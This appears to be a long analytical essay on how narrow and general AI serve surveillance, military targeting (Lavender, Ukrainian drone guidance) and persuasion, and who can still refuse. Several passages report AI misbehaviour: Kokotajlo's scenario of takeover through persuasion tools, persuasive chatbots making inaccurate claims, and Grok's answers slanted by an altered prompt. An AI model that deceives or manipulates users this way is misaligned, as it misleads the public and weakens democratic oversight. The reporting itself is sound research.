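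These reports show that people who appear to work for or sell to security agencies want such help. They don't show that anyone built or used the tools, and OpenAI said it had no evidence of this in the travel case. The reports also leave out anyone who runs an open model on their own computers, where no company can see the requests. The travel-warning system is itself a narrow one. The user wanted a general-purpose model to help plan it, which a competent engineer could also have done.

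### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense openly disagreed about whether AI models should have limits on surveillance. The department had been using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations since 2024. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to make its AI contracts permit any lawful use. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused on 26 February.

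According to a judge's summary in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Anthropic held that Claude was not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons or in the mass surveillance of Americans. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon's spokesman said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The administration objected that the president and the department, not a technology company, should control military operations.

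In public, the two sides disagreed more about who should decide what the Pentagon does than about what it should do. The word "lawful" is also broad. If an agency can legally buy the location records of millions of people, a contract that allows every lawful use may let the agency search them with a language model.

On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

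ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, that the decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of an essential product.

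On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, under a 2018 procurement law. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the law in the San Francisco case requires a bad motive, while the majority held that the 2018 law requires only a reasonable fear that the product might fail. The appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had no bad motive. As evidence for such a fear, the majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

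The exclusion under the 2018 law therefore stands, although it covers only the Defense Department's work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

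A supplier can check a government by refusing to allow a use of its product, much as an official can by refusing an order. The check is weak because the government can buy from someone else, and many people would object to a private company vetoing an elected government's lawful decisions. Such a veto matters more for general-purpose models than for narrow systems. Anthropic could build restrictions into Claude because the model can read a request and roughly identify its purpose, whereas a face matcher compares two photographs in the same way whether the person is a kidnapper or a journalist.

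### What a strict ban would take away

A strict ban would stop agencies from using language models to summarise tips, search case files in plain English, translate intercepted conversations and write code for new tools. The agencies would keep their cameras, face and number-plate matching, purchased records, maps and lists of rules. Those tools include nearly everything that Human Rights Watch documented in Xinjiang and most of what Iran used against unveiled women. A limited ban would not remove any part of these systems.

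Reading is the largest loss, and some invented numbers show how much it might matter. Suppose a country's 10 million people each send 20 messages a day, and one clerk can read 5,000 a day. Reading every message would take 40,000 clerks. If a narrow program that looks for suspicious words and contacts discards 99% of the messages, 400 clerks can read the rest. If a language model then discards 99% of those, four clerks can read what remains.

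The narrow program replaces 39,600 clerks, far more than the 396 replaced in the second step. It would also miss more, because people can avoid suspicious words more easily than they can hide their meaning from a good reader. But the second cut, from 400 clerks to four, could matter more to a ruler who fears his own officials. He could fill four posts with relatives, but he would have to trust 400 clerks not to leak what they read or warn their friends.

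## Evidence from wars and weapons tests

War tests narrow AI harder than policing does because the enemy jams it, hides from it and tries to fool it. Since 2023, the Israeli army has used software to propose targets in Gaza, and Ukraine's army has fitted many drones with automatic guidance. Both wars show which soldiers a narrow system can replace, and therefore which ones a ruler would still need if he used such weapons against his own country.

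### From sensor to strike

The US military divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. If soldiers have hidden a rocket launcher in a wood, for example, the attacking army has to notice it, work out exactly where it is and keep watching in case it moves. A commander then decides whether to attack and with which weapon, a crew fires, and someone checks whether they hit it.

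| Step | What narrow systems can do | What people usually still do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Search drone footage, rate people by their phone records | Choose where to look and how high to set the threshold |
| Fix | Match an object or a phone to a place on the map | Check that it is the right object or person |
| Track | Follow a vehicle, send an alert when a phone enters a house | Choose whom to follow |
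| Target | Recommend targets, estimate how many civilians are nearby | Approve the attack and choose the weapon |
| Engage | Steer a drone through its last few hundred metres | Arm and launch it, and pick what it should hit |
| Assess | Compare pictures from before and after | Decide whether to attack again |

A decision-support system can help with every step up to the approval of an attack, which it leaves to a person, whereas an autonomous weapon can attack without that approval. According to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026), the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when or where. A drone that a pilot steers all the way is not autonomous. Some autonomous weapons contain no AI. For example, warships have carried guns since the 1980s that can fire automatically at incoming missiles on their radar.

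### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Early in the Gaza war, the Israeli army ran short of approved targets. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) recounts a cabinet meeting about 48 hours after the war began in October 2023. The chief of staff reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000.

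The Gospel, one of the systems that produced targets, lists buildings. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the May 2021 war the machine produced 100 in a day. GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that these figures show how fast the army could propose targets, not how many it approved or struck.

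A second system, Lavender, rates people. Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks it probably uses positive unlabelled learning. Developers give the program data on people the army already believes are militants, and on a much larger number whose status is unknown. The program finds features that the suspected militants share and scores everyone else on how closely they match. In a book, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, gave examples of these features, such as being in a chat group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Families who have fled their homes in a war may also do both.

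AI Incident Database's *'Lavender'* (2024) reproduces an investigation by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, which interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and at its peak marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and judged 90% of them correct. The army then let officers act on the list without looking at the evidence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. Another program, Where's Daddy?, sent an alert when a marked man entered his family's home, and the air force bombed the house. Two officers said the army allowed the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

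At 20 seconds each, 26 officers could check 37,000 names in one eight-hour day. If each name took a full working day, the list would occupy about 160 officers for a year. Most of the saving in labor therefore came from the army's decision to stop checking properly.

An error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 wrong names. The true number could be higher, because the officers said they lowered the threshold on days when they ran out of targets, which added police and civil defence workers to the list. A correct name could also lead to the wrong house if the man had given his phone to his brother. But the army did not attack everyone on the list. One officer said it stopped bombing junior militants on a large scale after a week or two, mainly to save bombs.

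The army rejected much of this account. In a statement to the Guardian, which appears in the AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the army described Lavender as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said it used no AI that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one, and that analysts had to examine every target independently.

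The denial about prediction is hard to believe. Human Rights Watch describes a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of AI said the unit used machine learning "for finding new terrorists". It is harder to tell how carefully officers checked the names, because the accounts of six anonymous officers conflict with the army's written rules. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the systems, but argues that the army used the systems more for speed than for accuracy.

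By 2026 the army was publicly promoting that speed. Arutz Sheva's *מהתרעה על טילים ועד תכנון תקיפות* reports that, at a forum on 2 November, the army said AI helps it identify and classify targets and shortens the time needed to plan strikes. The army has also decided to create a new arm for AI and unmanned vehicles.

AI accounts for only part of the speed. Tzayad, a digital system made by Elbit, shows commanders where their own forces and the enemy are. In July 2026 an Elbit executive said it had cut the time needed to bring in artillery or air strikes from 40–50 minutes to between one and seven. According to Forbes BiH's *Izraelski sistem identifikovao 850.000 navodnih meta u dvije godine rata*, his slides also listed 850,000 "real-time" targets for Tzayad by the end of 2025, or about 1,000 a day. Elbit later said this number measured system activity, not actual enemy targets. Elbit did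 not win a contract to add AI for tactical decisions until 2026, so much of the earlier gain in speed probably came from connecting people faster.

Ben Daniel argues that Israel could not have killed on such a scale without AI. It is doubtful that the firepower depended on AI, because air forces destroyed whole cities in the 1940s without AI-generated target lists. Netanyahu reportedly told the chief of staff that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. But Ben Daniel also argues that the lists made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. An officer who would refuse to flatten a district may approve bombing it one house at a time. If so, a decision-support system can make officers less likely to refuse, even if it replaces none of them.

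The lists also gave junior officers more power. One of them told +972 that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking program on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. Automating targeting this way doesn't necessarily give a ruler closer control over it.

### Drones with automatic guidance in Ukraine

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones. A pilot watches through the drone's camera and steers the explosive-carrying drone into the target. Radio jamming or a hill can break the connection just before impact. With automatic terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and the software keeps steering towards it, even if the connection fails. Litnarovych (2026) reports that the software takes over for the last several hundred metres.

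Ukrainian developers retrained publicly available AI models on footage from the front. According to a think-tank report described by Breaking Defense (2025), this raised the chance of hitting a target "three- or four-fold". For example, if one in five manually steered drones hit its target, a unit would need an average of five drones per hit, and the improvement would reduce that to fewer than two. The estimate comes from wartime use, not a controlled comparison, so crews with drones using these models may also have had more skill or easier targets.

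Soldiers disagree about how well AI targeting works. One operator told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" that worked poorly against moving vehicles. In the same article, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee said Russia had done better by attaching fibre-optic cables to its drones, which makes them impossible to jam. But AI targeting has spread since its early trials. Trench Art reports that Ukraine adopted it on a large scale for short-range FPV drones in 2025 and for longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, and that it largely solved the jamming problem.

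In September 2026, one unnamed defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet fixed-wing drones against targets inside Russia in three months. Most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The figure doesn't show how many targets were destroyed. Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, so drones with advanced AI may still be a small part of the total.

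People usually still choose the target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI helps with separate tasks, such as recognising objects in footage and navigating, but typically doesn't find, select and attack targets entirely by itself. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2026) describes AI drones that propose targets while the operator confirms which are real. The Hornet may be closer to an autonomous weapon. Janes describes its optical system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously, though crews may not let it do all of this.

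Both bans would leave these drones legal, even if the software also picks which tank to hit.

### An AI pilot against a human one

Controlled tests can separate a machine's skill from everything else that affects a battle. In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another. The winner, made by Heron Systems, then won all five of its simulated fights against an experienced US Air Force F-16 pilot, who wore a virtual-reality headset.

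The program had learned by repeatedly fighting simulated opponents and adjusting itself to score better. It was very good at aiming at an opponent head-on, which safety rules forbid pilots to practise in real aircraft. But the simulator gave it its opponent's exact position, which a real fighter's sensors often can't provide. The only weapon was a gun, whereas real fighters mostly use missiles from much further away.

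DARPA and the Air Force next put AI programs into the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, coming within about 600 metres of it. Safety pilots on board the X-62A didn't need to take over during the fights. DARPA did not announce who won. Over 21 test flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of the software that controls the aircraft. In 2025 the Swedish company Saab tested an AI pilot in a Gripen fighter, and the US Air Force began flying prototypes of uncrewed jets meant to accompany its fighters.

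These trials show that a narrow system can equal or beat an expert at a well-defined part of combat, but not that it can do a pilot's whole job, which includes recognising an airliner that has strayed off course or questioning an order that makes no sense. An AI pilot also replaces only the human pilot, and engineers and ground crew still have to keep the aircraft flying.

### Striking targets and ruling a country

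The ability to hit targets is a small part of controlling people. By July 2025 the war in Gaza had damaged or destroyed about 78% of the territory's structures, according to UN satellite analysis cited by Ben Daniel. Yet after the ceasefire that October, Hamas's police and gunmen returned to the streets in areas Israeli troops had left. In Turkey in July 2016, rebel pilots bombed parliament with F-16s, but the coup failed within a day because crowds and loyal forces opposed the rebels on the ground.

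Machines can do a little of the work of ground troops. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only flying drones and remote-controlled ground robots. The prisoners walked to Ukrainian lines, where soldiers took charge of them. Guarding a city of frightened civilians for months would be much harder for machines.

Removing the pilot from an aircraft doesn't necessarily reduce how many people a force needs. In 2011 the US Air Force said that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people, while an F-16 mission took fewer than 100. The two figures cover different lengths of time. Ukraine's small drones need far fewer people, but they still need some. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that Ukraine's drone industry also depends on factories, electricity, transport, the Starlink satellite network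 and imported parts. Nearly all Ukraine's drones used Chinese components in the first year of the war, and about 38% of the components were still Chinese in 2025.

A ruler who built his power on narrow AI weapons would depend on all the people in the table below. The last column is a rough judgement, since much depends on how many weapons he has stockpiled.

| Staff | Their work | How soon he would notice if they refused |
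|---|---|---|
| Commanders and operators | Choose the area and the targets, order the launch | Immediately |
| Armourers and launch crews | Fit batteries and explosives, prepare the drones | Within hours |
| Signals and software staff | Maintain radio links, maps and recognition programs | Within hours or days |
| Mechanics and drivers | Repair weapons, deliver fuel and ammunition | Within days or weeks |
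| Factory workers and importers | Replace what the force uses up | Within months |
| Troops, police and prison guards | Hold buildings, search homes, guard prisoners | As soon as he needs to control the streets |

Protesters are also harder for a recognition program to identify than tanks, because they look like any other citizen. The ruler would have to choose targets in his own capital by face matching or by scores like Lavender's. At an error rate of 10%, he would kill many people whose relatives serve in his police.

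### Who can still refuse

Soldiers sometimes disobey orders to kill civilians. On 29 October 1956, an Israeli border police commander ordered his men to shoot anyone who broke a new curfew in several Arab villages, though he knew people out working had not heard about it. Police in Kafr Qasim killed nearly 50 of them. In neighbouring villages, platoon commanders with the same order let returning workers go home. An Israeli court later ruled that soldiers must disobey an order that is manifestly unlawful.

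A narrow weapon instructed to shoot anyone outdoors after five o'clock would have fired in every village, because it would have recognised people and read the clock correctly, and nothing in its training would have stopped it. A ban on general AI would not change this, because the understanding needed to recognise an unlawful order is part of what makes AI general. Engineers could build in a simple limit, such as preventing drones from firing inside the capital, but whoever controls the software could remove it. The limit would also stop the army from using them to defend the capital against a real coup.

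The counterargument is that drones have crews who can refuse to serve, and there is good evidence that they sometimes do. In 2014, 43 veterans of Israel's Unit 8200 said they would no longer take part in its surveillance of Palestinians. The surveillance continued. In July 2023, more than 1,100 Israeli air force reservists, including drone operators and pilots, signed a letter threatening to stop volunteering for duty if the government went ahead with a law limiting the courts. Parliament passed the law three days later, though the Supreme Court struck it down in January 2024.

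Refusal is also less effective when a ruler needs fewer people. Suppose one soldier in twenty would obey an order to attack the country's own parliament. An army of 10,000 would then contain 500 such soldiers, far too few to occupy a capital but enough to crew 100 drones with five people each. The ruler would only have to find those 500 without anyone reporting the plot, and wouldn't have to persuade the other 9,500.

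Those 9,500 could still fight back, and rival units are probably the strongest check on such a plot. They may have their own drones, and they can surround the launch crews and cut off supplies. But automatic guidance would stop loyal troops from defending themselves by jamming a plotter's drones. In Ukraine, it is meant to let drones hit their targets despite jamming. An operator who changed his mind might also be unable to call the drone back.

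Mechanics and factory workers are a slower check. A government that means to rule for ten years needs their work all the time, but a coup may be over in two days, long before a stockpile runs out. They may also not know what they are helping with. A technician who replaces a drone's battery doesn't see where the drone goes, and he learns about the attack from the news after it is over.

The people best placed to refuse are the operators, and the design of a system affects how easily they can. An operator who must approve each attack can prevent it by doing nothing, but has to intervene if the machine attacks unless stopped. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the US military secretly approved new targeting principles in April 2026 that describe a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor it. According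 to the document, future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

Even operators who must approve every attack may stop using their judgement. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each target said he had added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". He also said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." But he and five colleagues later described the system to journalists. Any person a ruler still needs for an attack can refuse to take part or disclose it later, which a machine cannot do.

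Suppliers can also refuse, as Anthropic did when it would not drop its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude, but they may not keep refusing for long. PAX and Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* (2026) concludes that technology companies have abandoned their own ethical limits on military work, and that a few firms with close ties to government hold a dangerous amount of power.

A ban on general AI would therefore preserve refusal mostly by leaving work to people who could refuse to do it, and the strict ban would leave them more work than the limited one. In June 2026 the Pentagon said it was building a network of AI agents to give commanders information faster. If those agents use language models, as seems likely, the strict ban would forbid them and staff officers would do the work instead. Those officers might object to an illegal plan while preparing it.

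### Rules on autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, doesn't ban them in its January 2023 version. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". Senior officials have to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this if the need is urgent. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the department should update its definitions because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

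No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the ordinary laws of war apply to them. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a conference in Geneva by giving government experts two years to develop an international instrument. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered negotiations on a binding treaty, which 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

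Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries at the conference wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a treaty.

Even a binding treaty might do little to stop a ruler from using autonomous weapons at home. The convention covers civil wars for states that have accepted a 2001 amendment, but the amendment excludes riots and other internal disturbances that fall short of armed conflict. Unless the new treaty goes further, a government could send autonomous drones against a crowd without violating the treaty, though doing so might well violate human rights law. The US directive has a similar gap, since it binds the Defense Department but not the police or the Department of Homeland Security.

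## Experiments on persuasion, propaganda and censorship

A ruler who could easily change people's minds would need fewer police and drones. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that persuasion software could bring about an AI takeover before anyone builds general AI, and without any AI that has its own goals. People would still hold every office and command every army, but they would belong to movements that had used the software to win converts and make their members more dogmatic.

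Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, had several persuasion tools in mind. Some test messages on different parts of the public, some choose what people see in their news feeds, and some are chatbots that argue with people directly. Another, a "coach", would read a conversation and advise a human persuader what to say next.

| Premise | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Persuasion tools can become powerful before general AI exists | Developers can measure persuasion and train a system to improve at it |
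| The tools will improve faster than people's defences | People don't learn to ignore them, and opponents' replies don't cancel them out |
| A few movements will get most of the benefit | The best tools need money, data or users that small groups lack |
| Converts will stay converted | The effect lasts, or the movement can keep renewing it |

Kokotajlo expected gradual progress and only a modest decline in how well societies reason. He thought even this decline could matter, because a society that reasons badly may lose control of its future long before it notices. He later said the essay's subtitle, which asks about "AI takeover without AGI or agency", was a mistake.

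### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

The first premise has held up well, at least for language models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

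To make chatbots more persuasive, the researchers trained a scoring model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small, openly available model from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a much larger version of GPT-4o. Telling models to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than only telling them to persuade. Personal information about the participant added less than half a point, although many people fear personalised propaganda most.

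The most persuasive models tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to invent evidence didn't make it more persuasive. The errors were probably a side effect of making so many claims.

Unlike these trials, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) included human opponents. Its four experiments had 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Debaters got weeks to prepare, and the best persuaders in most groups won up to £1,000. The table gives each group's effect on opinion, in points on the 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat.

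| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims, which changed their views about as much as true ones.

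Persuasion affected behaviour too. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while professional canvassers increased it by 7 pence. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the conversations that changed attitudes most did not reliably change behaviour most, so a plotter can't use a trial that measures opinions to predict how many people would march for him.

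The results support the fourth premise, that converts stay converted, much less. In the 2025 trials, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study's follow-up, five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A movement could talk to its converts again, but nobody knows whether repeated conversations would add to the original effect or only restore what had faded.

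### Paid participants and inattentive voters

Political campaigns usually achieve far less than these experiments. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. Its best estimate is that mail, phone calls and canvassing have no effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election. Campaigns sometimes persuaded people many months before the vote, but the effect wore off before election day. They had more success in primaries and referendums, where voters can't rely on party labels.

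In trials, chatbots have changed people's views of candidates less than their views of policies. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot before the 2024 US election moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the effect of an ordinary political advertisement, and the effects in Canada and Poland were larger. Still, a voter who moves from 10 to 14 on that scale will almost certainly vote the same way as before.

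Much of the gap between trials and elections comes from attention. Trial participants are paid to spend a quarter of an hour reading and replying, whereas most voters never open the chat window and those who do can close it at any time. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested how much attention matters by advertising a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offering people $1 to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages.

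Chen and colleagues assume that one in twenty of those who chatted changed their minds for good. At that rate, making the same offer to all of Wisconsin's roughly 4.7 million adults would gain about 2,000 votes, while Donald Trump won the state by about 29,000 in 2024. They estimate that a chatbot costs $48–74 per vote, compared with $100 for video advertising, but it is hard to use on enough people. They also make the generous assumption that it would work as well outside the survey as in it.

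Voters also hear opposing arguments, while in most persuasion trials one persuader makes one case, often on a policy the participant has rarely thought about. By the end of an election campaign, voters have heard most of the arguments that matter to them, and many choose by party. The 2026 trials fit this explanation, since the AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among participants who knew less about the issue.

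Getting people's attention would be less of a problem if they were already talking to the persuader. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that supply them could gain power by choosing which positions their models will argue for. Ordinary use doesn't seem to sway voters by itself. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave Californian voters a chatbot that was meant to answer questions about the 2024 referendums, not to persuade, and it had no clear effect on turnout or on how they voted.

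Users would probably notice a crude attempt to slant a chatbot's answers. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Users noticed the problem within hours, but a slight slant in answers about taxes or judges would be much harder to detect.

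### Feeds and advertisements

Feed ranking and advertisement targeting are narrow tasks. Developers train a program on people's past behavior to predict which post someone will watch or which advertisement they will click. Such programs already reach a mass audience, unlike persuasive chatbots.

In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political ads from some users' feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Among the about 63,000 users in the experiment, removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout or opinions of the candidates. The Cato Institute's summary gives an upper limit of 30 net votes per $1,000 of advertising, so the ads may still have been worth buying.

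Changing users' feeds also had little effect in 2020. Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* lists experiments which found that reshared posts had no detectable effect on beliefs and that posts from like-minded sources were common but not polarising. These experiments changed some users' feeds for a few months while everyone around them kept the ordinary version, so they can't show what years of a slanted feed would do to a whole country.

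A later experiment on X did find an effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on several questions, such as the criminal investigations of Trump, but their party loyalty did not shift. Switching the algorithm off did not move people back, apparently because they had begun following conservative accounts while it was on. If this holds more generally, a platform owner could use a narrow system to change opinion a little, and the change would persist after the system was turned off.

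Romania's 2024 presidential election is the most serious case of possible feed manipulation. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in the polls, won the first round in November with 23% of the vote after his videos spread on TikTok. Romanian intelligence reported that a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active shortly before the vote. The constitutional court annulled the election, and the authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun.

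No one has established how many votes the accounts gained Georgescu. George Simion, who courted Georgescu's supporters, won 41% in the first round of the May 2025 rerun but lost the run-off. His first-round result suggests that much of Georgescu's support was probably real. Feed manipulation may have brought Georgescu, an outsider, close to the presidency, but it gave him no way to resist the court that annulled the original election.

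### AI propaganda operations in 2025 and 2026

Propagandists have used language models mainly to produce more propaganda. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. After the site began using OpenAI's models to rewrite other outlets' articles, it published more than twice as many articles per day, on a wider range of subjects. Readers in a survey experiment found these articles about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

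In late 2023 the site helped spread its best-known story, a false claim that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid. Some members of Congress repeated the claim or heard it from colleagues while debating further aid. People had invented the story and planted it using a video and forged documents, while AI made the site look like a busy newspaper.

Other operations had large output and small audiences. In June 2025 OpenAI described ten cases of misuse, several of which were covert propaganda campaigns from countries including China, Russia and Iran. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, said that AI had not generally brought the campaigns more engagement. Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported on a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas and to decide when each one should comment, like or share. The personas interacted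 with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Its English-language site had only about a thousand visitors a month, according to the monitoring company NewsGuard, which suspected that the network was really aimed at chatbots. In NewsGuard's test in early 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Researchers writing in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later got 5% with different questions, and concluded that chatbots mostly cited the network when little else was available on a subject. The network reached more people through chatbots than through its own pages only if many people asked chatbots such questions.

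In February 2026 OpenAI described a user, apparently connected with Chinese law enforcement, who had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign against the government's critics abroad. The reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The staff had used forged American court documents to try to get one dissident's account taken down. OpenAI matched some of this to real online activity. The campaign did its clearest damage to the people it harassed, and it could silence them without persuading anyone.

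Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that election campaigns and covert propagandists have begun using AI to chat with people by text. Conversation worked best in the trials, but it still requires the target to reply.

### Free access to uncensored news

Censorship works even on people who aren't paying attention. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to tools for getting around China's internet censorship and compared them with students who had ordinary access. Nearly half of those offered the tools didn't use them. Those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites.

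Some students also received encouragement for four months, including $2.50 for each quiz they took on articles in the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. They kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, reports that 23% of the newly exposed students later paid for access themselves. The reading changed their views on many questions, moving the median student from the 47th to the 56th percentile of the whole group. According to the American Economic Association's summary, the students became more sceptical of the government, more pessimistic about the economy and more likely to plan to leave China.

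So ordinary journalism could persuade the students, but few of them looked for it, and this protected the government. Students who read the news passed on only a little of it to others, and Chen and Yang calculate that China's censorship could survive even if many people gained uncensored access. The wish to leave China may also help the government, since critics who emigrate can't join a protest in Beijing.

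The participants were students at elite universities, who may be more curious than most people or have more to lose. The experiment also took place in a calm period, and a crisis can create the demand that was missing. Censorship works best when it blocks things people won't miss. When China blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests, many users who had never taken an interest in politics found tools to bypass the block, and then discovered Facebook and Twitter too.

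### Government posts that change the subject

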